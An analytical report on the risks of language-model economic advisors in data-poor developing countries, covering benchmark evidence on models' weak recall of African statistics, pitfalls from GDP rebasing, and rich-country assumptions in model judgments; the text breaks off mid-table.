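# Risks of using language models as economic advisors in data-poor developing countries

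## What these advisors are and why local context matters

A language-model economic advisor is a chatbot or agent that gives economic advice to governments, firms or farmers and is built on a large language model, like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In poor countries, such advice used to come from consultants, donors and international lenders, and many firms and farmers got none. A chatbot can now produce a finished-looking memo in seconds, at little or no cost. How well the memo fits the country depends on how much information the model has about that country and how closely the country resembles the places described in most of the model's training text.

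Suppose a finance ministry asks a language model whether to cut its fuel subsidy. Four steps lie between the question and the policy. First, the model draws on facts, such as what the subsidy costs the budget, who buys the fuel, and how much diesel is used to move food to market. Second, it applies assumptions, often unstated. For example, a common recommendation is to remove the subsidy and compensate poor households in cash, which depends on the state being able to find and pay those households. Third, it traces the policy's effects, some of which offset others. More expensive diesel raises transport costs and therefore food prices, but the money saved lets the government borrow less or spend more elsewhere. Fourth, an official reads the answer, decides how far to trust it, perhaps checks a figure or two, and drafts a recommendation for the minister.

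An error at any one step can spoil the result even if the other three go well. The assumption about cash payments is easy to get wrong. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), an AI system in Bangladesh that used mobile phone data identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods did. A ministry with accurate fuel statistics and sound reasoning could still push families into hardship if the compensation never reached them.

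### Where the answers come from

Developers train a large language model by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers then train the model further, partly on human ratings of answers, so that it responds helpfully to questions.

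A trained model's knowledge of an economy comes from patterns in the text it processed, not from a stored table of statistics. It usually reproduces a figure that thousands of documents repeat, such as the American inflation rate in a well-known year, but it may miss one that appears only once, in a scanned report from a small statistics office. It can then generate a plausible number instead, in the same fluent prose. The available text is also skewed toward English, which accounted for 42.6 percent of the web addresses in the February 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, according to the World Bank's tabulation.

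The advice also depends on what developers connect to the model. A plain model, with nothing attached, answers from its training alone. With retrieval, software fetches documents or figures from an outside source, such as last month's import records for the fuel question, and adds them to the model's input. The model then composes its answer from them. Buenos Aires added retrieval to Boti, its WhatsApp chatbot for citizens, to help people find their way through more than 1,300 government procedures. An advisor can also use an economic model for the calculation. One example is a general equilibrium model, a system of equations in which prices, incomes and output across a whole economy adjust together after a shock. The language model turns the ministry's question into inputs, runs the equations and puts the results into words.

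Retrieval helps mostly with the facts and an attached economic model mostly with the reasoning, but both still need local data. A search can't find results from a household survey that was never carried out, and an economic model needs the country's own figures on who produces what and who buys it. Many consumer chatbots now search the web automatically for some questions but not others, so an official may not know which kind of advisor produced a given answer.

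### What makes an economy data-poor

A data-poor economy is a country whose official statistics are sparse, late, unreliable or hard to find in machine-readable form. The World Bank's Statistical Performance Indicators score national statistical systems from 0 to 100 on five pillars: how much people use the data, the services that deliver it, the statistics the country produces, their sources (censuses, surveys and administrative records), and the underlying infrastructure of laws, standards, skills and money. There is no agreed score below which a country counts as data-poor, and for this report the specific gaps in a country's data matter more than its ranking.

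Informal work is usually the largest gap. The World Bank reports that in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of workers are in firms with fewer than ten people, and more than half of all workers work for themselves. Payroll and tax records miss most of them. Old censuses cause errors that are harder to notice. Statisticians use the census to draw the samples for later surveys and to weight the results, so if the count is fifteen years old, every survey based on it is affected by its errors. Household surveys are the main source on what families spend on fuel and food, which is what the ministry in the example most needs to know, but many poor countries conduct them only at long intervals.

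The World Bank traces the shortage of data to underfunded statistical systems, too few people with the technical skills to collect and analyze data, and weak rules for managing it. Even the information that exists is often held in PDF manuals, legal documents, old computer systems and the memories of long-serving staff. In a World Bank survey of 24 low-income and lower-middle-income economies and 33 richer ones, officials cited data quality and availability more often than any other barrier to their governments' internal use of AI.

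### Who uses them now

Individual use in the poorest countries is still rare. By April 2025, only 0.7 percent of internet users in low-income countries were using ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries, 5.8 percent in upper-middle-income countries and nearly 25 percent in high-income countries, according to the World Bank. These shares exclude people without an internet connection, who number 2.2 billion worldwide according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). Use has probably risen since April 2025, because the technology is spreading fast.

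Firms have adopted AI much faster. The World Bank surveyed formal businesses with at least five employees in seven countries, including 360 in Kenya and 777 in Nigeria. Fewer than 5 percent of the Kenyan and Nigerian firms used AI in 2022, but about 40 percent did by 2025, the same rate as in the United States. About a fifth of small firms (5 to 19 workers) across the six developing countries surveyed had started using chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. The World Bank asked businesses when they first started using any AI technology, so a firm that tried a translation tool once counts the same as one that runs its stock control on AI. The survey also leaves out informal and very small businesses, where most people in poor countries work.

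Procurement records are the best evidence of how governments use AI. World Bank researchers used a language model to sort 6.1 million procurement contracts and identify those for AI systems that serve a government's internal work. They found 338 such contracts in 19 low-income countries and 1,302 in 48 lower-middle-income countries. The main uses were decision support, the analysis of satellite and map data, and early warning. The systems were overwhelmingly predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies based on past data. Such a system might flag which tax returns deserve an audit, but it doesn't recommend what the tax should be.

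Governments are also planning to use AI, and Mozambique has announced several such plans in a short time. In July 2025, Lusa's *Mozambique* (2025) reported that the cabinet had approved a fiscal plan that included AI tools for the tax authorities, among other measures to raise revenue by 2028. A digital plan for public finances for 2026–2030 followed, which aims to make the state's financial processes more automated, transparent and integrated, according to Observador's *Governo moçambicano quer inteligência artificial a ajudar gestão das finanças do Estado* (2026). Whitehead (2026), in *Mozambique to Bring AI Into Public Finance Management Under 2026–2035 Strategy*, reported a newly approved ten-year strategy that also provides for AI. In December, allAfrica's *Mozambique* (2026) reported that a national AI strategy for 2027–2031 was in preparation. Such national strategies are rare in low-income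 countries. More than 80 countries had published one by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so.

The Mozambican government's public aims concern handling money and taxes, and include little about economic advice. A tool closer to an advisor has come from outside the state. In November 2026, the economist Tânia Tomé launched Succenergy, an AI platform meant to help small entrepreneurs develop projects, understand finance and improve their chances of getting funding, according to Executive Digest's *Economista moçambicana lança plataforma de IA para apoiar acesso a financiamento* (2026).

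There are almost no documented cases of ministries taking economic advice from chatbots. One of the closest comes from South Africa, which is richer and has better statistics than most countries in this discussion. In August 2026, its public service department introduced a chatbot that gives officials policy updates, circulars and legislation in nine official languages. "This chatbot does not make decisions," the minister, Inkosi Mzamo Buthelezi, said in ITWeb's *DPSA intros multilingual AI chatbot* (2026). It is a reference tool for rules, and nobody presents it as a source of views on subsidies or exchange rates.

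The lack of recorded use is weak evidence that officials don't consult language models. An adviser can paste a question into a free chatbot without signing a contract or filing a report, and the World Bank concedes that procurement data may miss some uses. One hint of undeclared use came in April 2026, when South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft AI policy because it contained fabricated, AI-generated references, as Africa Confidential's *Cheaper robots, revolutionary consequences* (2026) reported. So at least some policy drafting already involves these tools, and outsiders tend to learn of it only when something goes wrong.

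### Contextual mismatch

The central technical worry is what the World Bank calls contextual mismatch, a gap between the setting a system was built from and the setting where people use it. The clearest examples are medical. A research group affiliated with the University of Oxford used records from British emergency departments to train a model to triage suspected COVID-19 patients. The model performed much worse on data from two hospitals in Viet Nam, because the patients there differed in age, health and exposure to disease. In Nigeria, a tool that supports medical decisions recommended too many laboratory tests because it reflected the norms of high-income countries. Both tools applied patterns that held well enough where their data came from.

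Long before AI, economists called a version of this idea "inappropriate technology." Inventors design for local conditions, including the mix of land, labor and capital, the skills of the workforce, regulations, and the problems that buyers will pay to solve. A labor-saving machine that is worth buying where wages are high and credit is cheap can be a bad purchase where wages are low and credit is scarce, even if it works perfectly. The World Bank gives the example of a tractor designed for thousand-acre fields of corn or soybeans, in places with the diesel supplies and financing to support it. The same tractor is nearly useless to a smallholder in Sub-Saharan Africa who grows cassava, sorghum and millet on less than an acre.

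Economic advice similarly reflects the place it comes from. Advice to replace a fuel subsidy with targeted transfers assumes that the government has a register of households and a way to pay them, and advice to tax property assumes a record of who owns it. A model trained mostly on text from countries that have these things may leave them out of its answer because they are too obvious to mention there.

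A farmer can see that a tractor is too big for the plot, but the World Bank notes that AI's mismatch with local conditions is hidden behind "seemingly confident and expert outputs". A memo about Mozambique based on patterns in American and European text reads just like one based on Mozambican evidence. Doctors are more likely than economic policymakers to discover a mismatch. Researchers could check the triage model against the Vietnamese hospitals' records, whereas the effects of a bad subsidy reform emerge over years and are hard to separate from those of harvests, elections and world oil prices. The medical cases therefore show that mismatch happens and can be large, but measuring its size in economic advice requires tests on economic questions.

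### The case for using them anyway

Despite all this, the World Bank wants poor countries to adopt AI quickly. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, called the technology "a lifeline" that developing economies should seize (World Bank, 2026).

The case for AI advisors is that poor countries have too few agronomists, business specialists, doctors and skilled officials, and training more takes a generation. AI could help sooner because it can take over some of an expert's tasks without replacing the whole job. People may then need less training to enter expert occupations. A junior extension officer with an AI tool could identify pests and interpret soil readings, which used to require a trained agronomist, and the agronomist could spend the time on harder problems. Similarly, a policy analyst could use AI-powered simulations to do part of a town planner's job. Development economists add that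 a technology tends to bring the largest gains where the resource it supplements is scarcest. By that reasoning, an AI economist is worth far more in a ministry with three economists than in one with three hundred.

The value of these advisors also depends on what other advice people can get. The International Monetary Fund has provided technical assistance to Mozambique for more than three decades (Palacio, 2025, *Fortalecimento da Gestão das Finanças Públicas em Moçambique*), but a district official or a shopkeeper has never had that kind of access. For them, the realistic alternative to a flawed advisor is no advisor. Even one that errs fairly often could be better than none, provided its errors do little harm and its users can spot the worst of them.

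Delaying adoption is also risky, because countries that wait for perfect evidence may fall further behind. The World Bank expects the productivity gains from AI to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones on current trends, and attributes about two-thirds of that gap to wider adoption in advanced economies. In the most optimistic scenario it cites, AI raises annual potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones.

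Some AI systems have worked well in developing countries. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts led some smallholders to raise their farm spending by as much as a third, while others saved up to $560 each. Kenya's judiciary uses an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to more than 1,500 mediators, which has helped to cut a large backlog. But these are predictive systems built for narrow tasks, and their results are weak evidence of how well a general chatbot gives economic advice. The evidence on chatbots is more mixed. A Kenyan business assistant on WhatsApp, for example, helped only the firms that were already doing well.

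The World Bank advises governments to adopt existing AI, adapt it to local languages, laws and data, and build frontier models of their own only much later, if ever. It expects the biggest benefits to come from adaptation. But adaptation depends on local records and on people who know the country well enough to notice a wrong answer, and a data-poor economy is short of both.

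## What models know about poor countries' economies

A language model needs a country's basic figures to advise its finance ministry on a fuel subsidy. Researchers have tested models' recall of such figures against official statistics, and the models get far fewer right for African countries than for rich ones. Some official figures are also badly out of date, and others don't exist.

### The NaijaFacts test

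A model can get a fact about Nigeria wrong for two reasons. It may have a knowledge gap, meaning its training never supplied the fact, so it answers wrongly in every language. Or it may have a language gap, meaning it can answer correctly in English but is less accurate when asked in a language with little digital text. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to measure the two gaps separately.

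Native speakers and statistics experts at Nigeria's Obafemi Awolowo University wrote 100 questions about the country in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. Most are about population and health, such as the average number of children per woman. The researchers asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, using answers from those countries' official statistics. Asking 100 questions about three countries in five languages gave 1,500 items for each model.

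Six of the eight models were large and general-purpose, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The other two were small models that developers had adapted to African languages. All eight answered without search or documents. Claude Opus 5 marked the answers against the official ones, accepting differences in rounding. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across all eight models, rounded to whole numbers.

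| Language of the question | About Nigeria | About the UK | About the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 49 | 50 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 18 | 45 | 44 |
| Hausa | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Igbo | 13 | 34 | 34 |
| Yoruba | 11 | 28 | 27 |

Only the language changes down a column, so the fall in accuracy measures the language gap. The differences across a row show the knowledge gap, because the question and language stay the same while the country changes. The models answer 11 percent of Nigerian questions correctly in Yoruba, and their low score could come from either gap. Switching to English raises it to about 20 percent, still well below the roughly 50 percent they score on British and American questions.

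The strongest models have the widest gap between their knowledge of the British and American economies and their knowledge of Nigeria's. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 scored between 66 and 79 percent on the British and American questions in English, but only 28 or 29 percent on the Nigerian ones. No model exceeded 31 percent on Nigeria in any language. Stronger models had learned many more British and American statistics than weaker ones, but not many more Nigerian ones.

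Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the knowledge gap matters much more than the language gap, because it lowers scores by 30 points in English, while the language gap lowers them by at most 9 points on Nigerian questions. The two gaps are closer in proportional terms. Switching from English to Yoruba removes about 45 percent of the models' correct answers, whichever country the questions are about, and switching from questions about Britain or America to questions about Nigeria removes about 60 percent. The knowledge gap is still larger, but language looks like a minor problem on Nigerian questions partly because the models answer so few of them correctly even in English.

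The researchers also checked whether the models knew the facts but failed to express them in a Nigerian language. They repeated the Nigerian questions in the four local languages and asked for answers in English. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yoruba and 0.5 for Pidgin, and fell slightly for Hausa and Igbo. These small changes are consistent with the models lacking the facts. Most of the answers are also numbers, which look much the same in any of these languages, so answering in English could do little to improve accuracy.

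From this, the researchers infer that a model that fails on a question in Yoruba doesn't know the fact, which goes a little too far. The question was still in Yoruba, so the model may have misread it or failed to connect it to something it had learned in English. Models gain 9 points when the question is in English, which suggests that this does happen. But translating the question doesn't fix the much larger number of answers that are wrong in English too.

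### How much language still matters

The World Bank reports a much bigger language gap. On tests of language understanding, mathematics and general knowledge, models were on average about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. This is partly because models trained mostly on Latin scripts tend to split other scripts into many small pieces that carry little meaning. Dialects can also reduce accuracy. In one study the World Bank cites, replacing one key word in a formal Arabic sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94 percent to about 65 percent.

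An average like this hides large differences between models. On the British and American questions in NaijaFacts, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did almost as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 answered about two-thirds fewer questions correctly. The best models also seem to understand Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria, better than the World Bank suggests when it writes that ChatGPT recognizes only 10 to 20 percent of Hausa sentences. GPT-5.6 answered 29 percent of the Nigerian questions correctly in Hausa and 28 percent in English, which would be unlikely if it understood only a fifth of the sentences. The language gap is therefore mostly a problem for people using weaker models.

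Adapting a model to local languages doesn't teach it local facts, so fluency in a language isn't evidence that a model's statistics about the country are accurate. Developers trained N-ATLaS, one of the two small models, on roughly 200,000 example instructions in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. It got 15 percent of the Nigerian questions right in English and only 6 percent in Igbo, although its developers' human evaluation had rated its Igbo writing above its Yoruba. The low score isn't surprising, because N-ATLaS is far smaller than the leading models.

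An earlier study, *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion about which gap is larger. Its dataset contains about 7,500 questions and answers about African culture, each tied to a picture, in 15 African languages and English. Switching from English to an African language lowered the models' scores by 2 to 19 points on the cultural questions and, in most cases, by 13 to 47 points on separate tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers took this as evidence that language is the main obstacle.

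Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to subject matter. They argue that models do well on questions about everyday culture because plenty of web text describes it, whereas official statistics barely appear. That can only be part of the answer, because models are also fairly weak on African culture. In the study by Tonja and colleagues, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 78 percent of the cultural questions correctly in English when it could choose from four options, but only 38 percent when it had to produce the answer itself. The two studies also measured different things. Tonja and colleagues compared how much models' accuracy fell on different tests when the language changed. They had no matching questions about a rich country, so their design can't show how large the knowledge gap is. NaijaFacts is the better guide for economic advice because it tests official figures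 and includes a comparison with a rich country.

### The rest of Africa

Nigeria might have been an unusual case, so Afolabi and colleagues wrote 118 to 125 English questions about each of the 54 African countries and put them to Claude Opus 5. It answered 98 percent of the politics questions correctly and 96 percent of the culture questions, but only 26 percent of the statistics questions. The statistics included economic indicators as well as fertility and mortality, so this part of the study is closer to what a finance ministry needs.

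This contrast could easily mislead an official who is deciding whether to trust a chatbot. The official might naturally test it with questions they can already answer, such as who governs the country or what its main landmarks are. The model would answer nearly all of these correctly, and the official might then trust its figure for household incomes.

Across all subjects, scores ranged from 29 percent for Chad to 58 percent for Morocco, with Mozambique at 39.5 percent and Nigeria at 36. Each country had about 120 questions, so a difference of a few points means little. The ranking doesn't simply follow the quality of a country's statistics. South Africa has one of the continent's best statistical systems but scored 47 percent, below Uganda at 54 and Guinea at 53.

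### Why the figures don't stick

Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the problem is the form of the data. The Nigerian figures are public, but they are in tables in PDF reports, while models learn mostly from prose. A model can therefore learn almost nothing about a statistic that is freely available. If they are right, letting the model look up official tables should help more than training it further on ordinary text.

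Other research also suggests that models have trouble recalling what is in tables. For *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) wrote 9,045 questions whose answers are lists drawn from Wikipedia tables, mostly on sports, entertainment, politics and films. They scored 34 models on how complete and accurate the lists were. Without extra time to reason, the best model scored below 37 percent. All the models improved greatly when they were given the relevant Wikipedia page. Numbers seem especially hard. In LocalBench, a test about American counties that Afolabi and colleagues cite, models got 57 percent of narrative questions right but less than 16 percent of numerical ones.

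But the PDF explanation is a guess that nobody has tested, and it can't be complete. British and American statistics also come in tables, though it probably helps that so many articles repeat those figures in sentences. The statistics for the 54 countries came from two databases that anyone can download, one run by the World Bank and the other by an international survey program. Models do badly on those figures too, so moving Nigerian statistics out of PDFs might not be enough if few people then wrote about them.

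### How far to trust these results

The main weakness of NaijaFacts is that 81 of its 100 Nigerian answers come from a single report, on the country's 2024 Demographic and Health Survey. A model trained on that report in a usable form could score much higher. The report came out in 2025, so some of the models may have finished training too early to learn much from it. The researchers reject this explanation for the low scores because the models did no better on the 2006 census. But only three questions draw on that census, too few to settle the matter. The 54-country result is stronger evidence, since it covers thousands of figures from other sources and is about as low.

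The headline figure of 20 percent may also overstate what the models know about the economy. Eleven of the Nigerian questions are about the statistical system, such as what an abbreviation stands for. The models answered 60 percent of those correctly, but less than 9 percent of the questions from the 2024 survey.

On the other hand, the marking was strict. Models were instructed to give only the answer, and a refusal counted as an error. A model that declines to give a figure for rural fertility is a much less dangerous advisor than one that makes it up, but both would have received the same mark. Numbers very close to the official one passed, but numbers further off got no credit, even where a rough figure would be good enough for policy. The questions are also mostly about population and health. A model could do better or worse on tax revenue, food prices or imports, which NaijaFacts didn't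 test in its comparison with Britain and America.

Earlier tests found similar regional gaps, although the models they tested are now out of date. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics, including GDP, unemployment and access to electricity, in about 200 countries. It measured error as the difference between the model's answer and the World Bank's figure, divided by the larger of the two. The average error was 32 percent for North America and 46 percent for Sub-Saharan Africa. Answers that cited the World Bank were no more accurate than the rest. *TiEBe* (2025), a set of more than 23,000 questions about notable events, also found large regional differences in every model tested, so the problem isn't limited to statistics.

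Models have also been worse at judging whether claims about Africa are true. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 600 news statements, half of them false, spread evenly over six regions. GPT-4o judged 43 percent of the African statements correctly, compared with 75 percent of the North American ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 66 and 97 percent. Letting the models consult Wikipedia made the African results worse, mainly because the models more often answered "unclear", which counted as a mistake. When the researchers supplied the right news article, every model scored at least 97 percent in every region. The models could use the evidence when they had it, but Wikipedia often didn't contain it or they failed to find it there.

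### When the official figure is wrong

All these tests need correct answers to mark the models' answers against. For the 54-country questions, Afolabi and colleagues dropped any statistic that was missing or ambiguous. They also took each indicator from a single source, because sources disagree. The World Bank's database and the national health surveys, for example, give different fertility rates. These choices are sensible in a test, but a ministry still has to deal with questions its statisticians can't answer.

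In *Poor Numbers* (2013), the economic historian Morten Jerven described the problem in African countries' economic statistics. Statistical offices with few staff and little money often extrapolated from old surveys, using rough assumptions about population growth and informal trade. Jerven argued that the resulting GDP figures were too unreliable for many of the comparisons that economists and donors made with them. In 2010, for example, Ghana's statisticians raised their estimate of GDP by about 60 percent, which moved the country from low-income to middle-income status.

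Ghana's revision was a rebasing. To calculate GDP, statisticians measure the economy in detail for one base year, then use each industry's weight in that year to add up output in later years. These weights become less accurate over time because new industries, such as mobile phone services, had almost no weight in the base year. In a rebasing, statisticians choose a more recent base year, bring in better surveys and recalculate. Measured GDP can jump as a result, even though actual output hasn't changed.

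International guidance recommends updating the base year for GDP every five years. Nigeria kept 1990 as its base year until 2014, when it switched to 2010 and measured GDP rose by 89 percent, according to allAfrica's *Rebasing Nigeria's GDP* (2025). A debt of 20 percent of the old GDP becomes 20 ÷ 1.89, or 10.6 percent of the new one. A model that recalled the old ratio would therefore give a debt-to-GDP ratio almost twice the one in the new accounts.

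That 2014 revision is now out of date, because Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics rebased GDP again in 2025, this time to 2019. Public debt stood at 149.39 trillion naira at the end of March 2025. GDP over the preceding 12 months was 277.49 trillion naira on the old series and 379.17 trillion on the new one, according to National Daily's *Nigeria’s Debt-to-GDP ratio falls to 39.4% after GDP rebasing*. Debt was therefore 53.8 percent of GDP on the old series and 39.4 percent on the new one, and the federal government's limit is 40 percent (Tunji 2025, *Rebasing shrinks Nigeria’s debt-to-GDP to 39.4% in Q1 2025*).

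A model using the old series would therefore place the finance ministry far over its limit and recommend cutting spending or raising taxes, while the same model using the new series could place it just within the limit. Nigeria's debt and the revenue it has for paying interest are the same in both cases, and a good human adviser would check them before advising on new loans.

Mixing the two series is worse than using either one consistently. Suppose the government's tax revenue is 10 percent of GDP on the old series and 7.3 percent on the new one. A model might take the debt ratio from a recent news article and the tax ratio from an older report.

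| GDP series | Debt (% of GDP) | Taxes (% of GDP, illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Old series for both | 53.8 | 10.0 |
| New series for both | 39.4 | 7.3 |
| New for debt, old for taxes | 39.4 | 10.0 |

The old accounts show heavy debt and the new ones show weak tax collection. When the model mixes them, both problems look smaller, and it might advise the ministry to borrow more and leave taxes unchanged.

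Mixing old and new GDP series can also produce growth that never happened. Nigeria's new accounts put GDP for 2024 at 372.8 trillion naira, 35.4 percent above the old estimate, according to Nairametrics' *NBS Factsheet* (2025). The old estimate was therefore about 275 trillion. A model that compared that estimate with the new series' figure for the year to March 2025 would calculate that the economy had grown by 38 percent in three months. On the new series alone, the increase is 1.7 percent, before adjusting for inflation.

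The size of the revision to Nigeria's GDP depends on the year, which could confuse even a careful reader. Finance in Africa reports that the 2025 rebasing raised GDP for 2019 by 41.7 percent, more than for 2024. In dollars, the new figures fall from $668 billion in 2019 to about $252 billion in 2024, because the naira lost most of its value. Documents still online give the International Monetary Fund's earlier estimate for 2024, which was $187.6 billion until the Fund adopted the new series in October 2025, according to Intelpoint's *Nigeria’s 2024 GDP just got a $65 billion boost*.

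Definitions of debt vary as well. The World Bank's *Bringing the Reform Gains Home* (2025) projected Nigeria's debt at 39.8 percent of GDP for 2025, down from 49.2 percent in 2024. The 2025 figure is close to the 39.4 percent in the newspapers partly by coincidence, because the World Bank's measure includes extra items, such as government guarantees and unpaid electricity subsidies.

NaijaFacts and WorldBench didn't measure how often models mix series like this, so the Nigerian example shows only how large the error can be. Plain models are probably prone to it, because years of articles and reports use the old figures and rarely give the base year.

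### When nobody collects the figure

Rebasing replaces an old figure with a better one, but some other figures may no longer be updated at all. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which supplied most of the Nigerian answers in NaijaFacts, have covered about 90 countries since 1984 and are often the best source on births, child deaths and living conditions. The United States paid for most of the program through its aid agency, USAID, but cut off the money in early 2025 while dismantling the agency. Stopgap funding from the Gates Foundation later allowed some surveys to continue. Nigeria had already finished the fieldwork for its 2024 survey when the United States cut the funding.

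The old results are still available, and Afolabi and colleagues downloaded some of them for their 54-country test. But countries that were due for a new survey may now have to wait years for one. International databases usually fill such gaps with estimates based on older surveys and on neighboring countries, and a model can easily repeat these estimates as if they were measurements.

Nigeria last completed a census in 2006 and postponed the one planned for 2023. Any more recent population total that a model gives is therefore a projection, and any per-person figure it calculates from that total relies on that projection.

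## Rich-country assumptions in models' judgments

Even a model with accurate figures for a country has to judge what they mean. If the finance ministry cuts its fuel subsidy and diesel prices jump, official statistics don't show how much worse off a poor household is or how much cash would make up for it. The model relies instead on what its training text suggests about how people react to gaining or losing money, and much of that text describes richer places.

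Naming a country in a question changes a model's answer only if the training text contained something distinctive about that country. Otherwise, the model follows the most common pattern in that text.

Giving a model relevant documents doesn't always correct its rich-country assumptions. Ziegler, Lothian and colleagues (2024), in *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking*, connected ChatGPT to negotiation documents for a 2023 United Nations treaty on marine life in international waters. When they asked about sharing the benefits from marine genetic resources, the chatbot consistently praised the treaty's fairness and largely ignored the problems poorer countries would have in implementing it. The researchers suspected that the bias came from both the underlying model and the documents, which gave too much space to rich countries' views. They didn't count how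 often this happened, so the case shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

Researchers measure such assumptions by comparing a model's predictions with survey answers from many countries, or by changing only the country's name in a question and checking whether the answer changes. They can also give a model many choices and work out what drives its decisions. All the evidence below comes from tests like these, and none of the researchers followed a government that acted on a model's answers.

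### Income and life satisfaction

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models could predict people's satisfaction with life. It used data on 64,000 people in 64 countries who had rated their satisfaction on a ten-point scale in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and living conditions. Each model received a person's country, income, health, education and other survey answers, and had to predict the rating. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, all now far behind the best models.

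The predictions missed by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression, which had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers in the same survey. More importantly, the part of the error that personal characteristics could explain was larger in countries with lower GDP per person, less internet use and lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. The remaining country-specific errors followed the same pattern for three of the models, but not for Claude.

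The models also underestimated the differences between countries. After adjustment for personal characteristics, actual life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions were mostly within half a point of that level, even though their input included each person's country.

The most important result for economic advice is that the models misjudged how life satisfaction varies with income. The survey asks people to place their household on a ten-step income ladder for their own country. Life satisfaction rose more with each step in the less developed half of the countries than in the more developed half, as one would expect if extra money matters more to people who have little. All four models predicted nearly the same increase in both halves, which was too small for the less developed countries and too large for the others.

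This could distort a policy choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one step up the ladder raises life satisfaction by 0.30 points in a poor country and 0.10 in a rich one, and a model uses 0.20 for both. The poor country's government can afford either a cash transfer that moves 100,000 poor people up one step or a training program that adds 25,000 points of life satisfaction in total. The transfer is the better choice because it adds 100,000 × 0.30 = 30,000 points, but the model estimates only 20,000 and recommends the training.

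The same error would affect advice on the fuel subsidy. If expensive diesel pushes someone down a step, the model would count a loss of 0.20 points instead of 0.30, and so underestimate both the harm and the value of compensation. A ministry would rarely ask for this calculation, but any recommendation about cash depends on an assumption, usually unstated, about how much money matters to the recipients. The slope in a survey is only a correlation, so a real transfer could have a larger or smaller effect than it suggests.

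One of the researchers, Powdthavee, has since tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on data from 93,901 people in 66 countries (*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, 2026). With all countries pooled, life satisfaction rose by 0.217 points per step of income among the real respondents and by 0.239 to 0.284 points in the models' predictions, so the newer models don't understate the overall link between income and satisfaction. But the study doesn't report separate slopes for richer and poorer countries, and a model could get the pooled slope about right while still using the same slope for every country.

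The newer models still underestimated how much people differ. Within income groups, the spread of predicted satisfaction was 24 to 60 percent narrower than the real spread. The models predicted more variation among poor people than among most richer groups, as in the real data. But they often misjudged how many people were very dissatisfied, which a government would want to know when deciding who needs help most.

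### The same chart for a different country

A model can also interpret the same data differently depending on which country it is told the data describe. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, removed the country names from 100 charts on topics such as unemployment, national debt and health. They told six models that each chart showed one of 60 countries, divided equally into high-, middle- and low-income groups, and asked for a summary and an opinion. Two other models scored how positive each opinion was, from 1 to 10, and their scores closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 150.

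GPT-4o mini and Phi-3.5 described the same charts significantly more favorably for the richer group in every comparison. Claude 3 Haiku and LLaVA-NeXT did so in two of the three comparisons, including the one between high- and low-income countries. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2-VL showed no significant bias between income groups.

In one of the study's most striking examples, Gemini 1.5 Flash described steady urbanization as a good sign for Germany and as stagnation for Burundi. This single contrast is weak evidence of a general bias, since the model showed no significant difference on average. However, its scores differed significantly for 16 percent of country pairs, which is more than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance but less than the 45 percent for GPT-4o mini.

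The prompt probably exaggerated the differences, because it told the models to form a clearly positive or negative opinion and to ensure "a polarized perspective", which few officials would ask for. Some differences could also be reasonable, since the same trend can be good for one country and bad for another. Others are harder to justify. For example, GPT-4o mini treated a falling birth rate as positive for the Netherlands and negative for Chad, although Chad's birth rate is among the highest in the world and one might expect the opposite.

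When the prompt included a sentence about how hard the country was working to improve, the share of country pairs with significant differences fell from 45 to 24 percent for GPT-4o mini but rose from 29 to 37 percent for Claude 3 Haiku.

Other models favor people from poor countries. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models choose between requests for access from people in the Global South and the Global North. GPT, Gemini and Claude tended to choose the person from the South, and did so more often the poorer that person's country was. Two small models, Gemma and Llama, chose the person from the South in only 11 to 13 percent of comparisons, even when the two countries' incomes were equal. Choosing who gets access is a different task from describing a chart, and a model that favors a poor applicant can still judge the prospects of the applicant's country too harshly.

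### Which outcomes the models favor

Economic advice also depends on how much weight the adviser gives to jobs, prices, debt and growth. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) estimated these weights with a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a choice at once to measure how much each one matters. GPT-4o mini played a minister or central banker in an unnamed "Country X" and rated five kinds of policy from 0 to 100. Each policy came with forecasts for seven outcomes, each set either higher or lower. That gave 128 combinations per policy, and Chupilkin ran each one 100 times, for a total of 64,000 ratings.

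| Outcome set higher instead of lower | Change in the policy's rating |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 |
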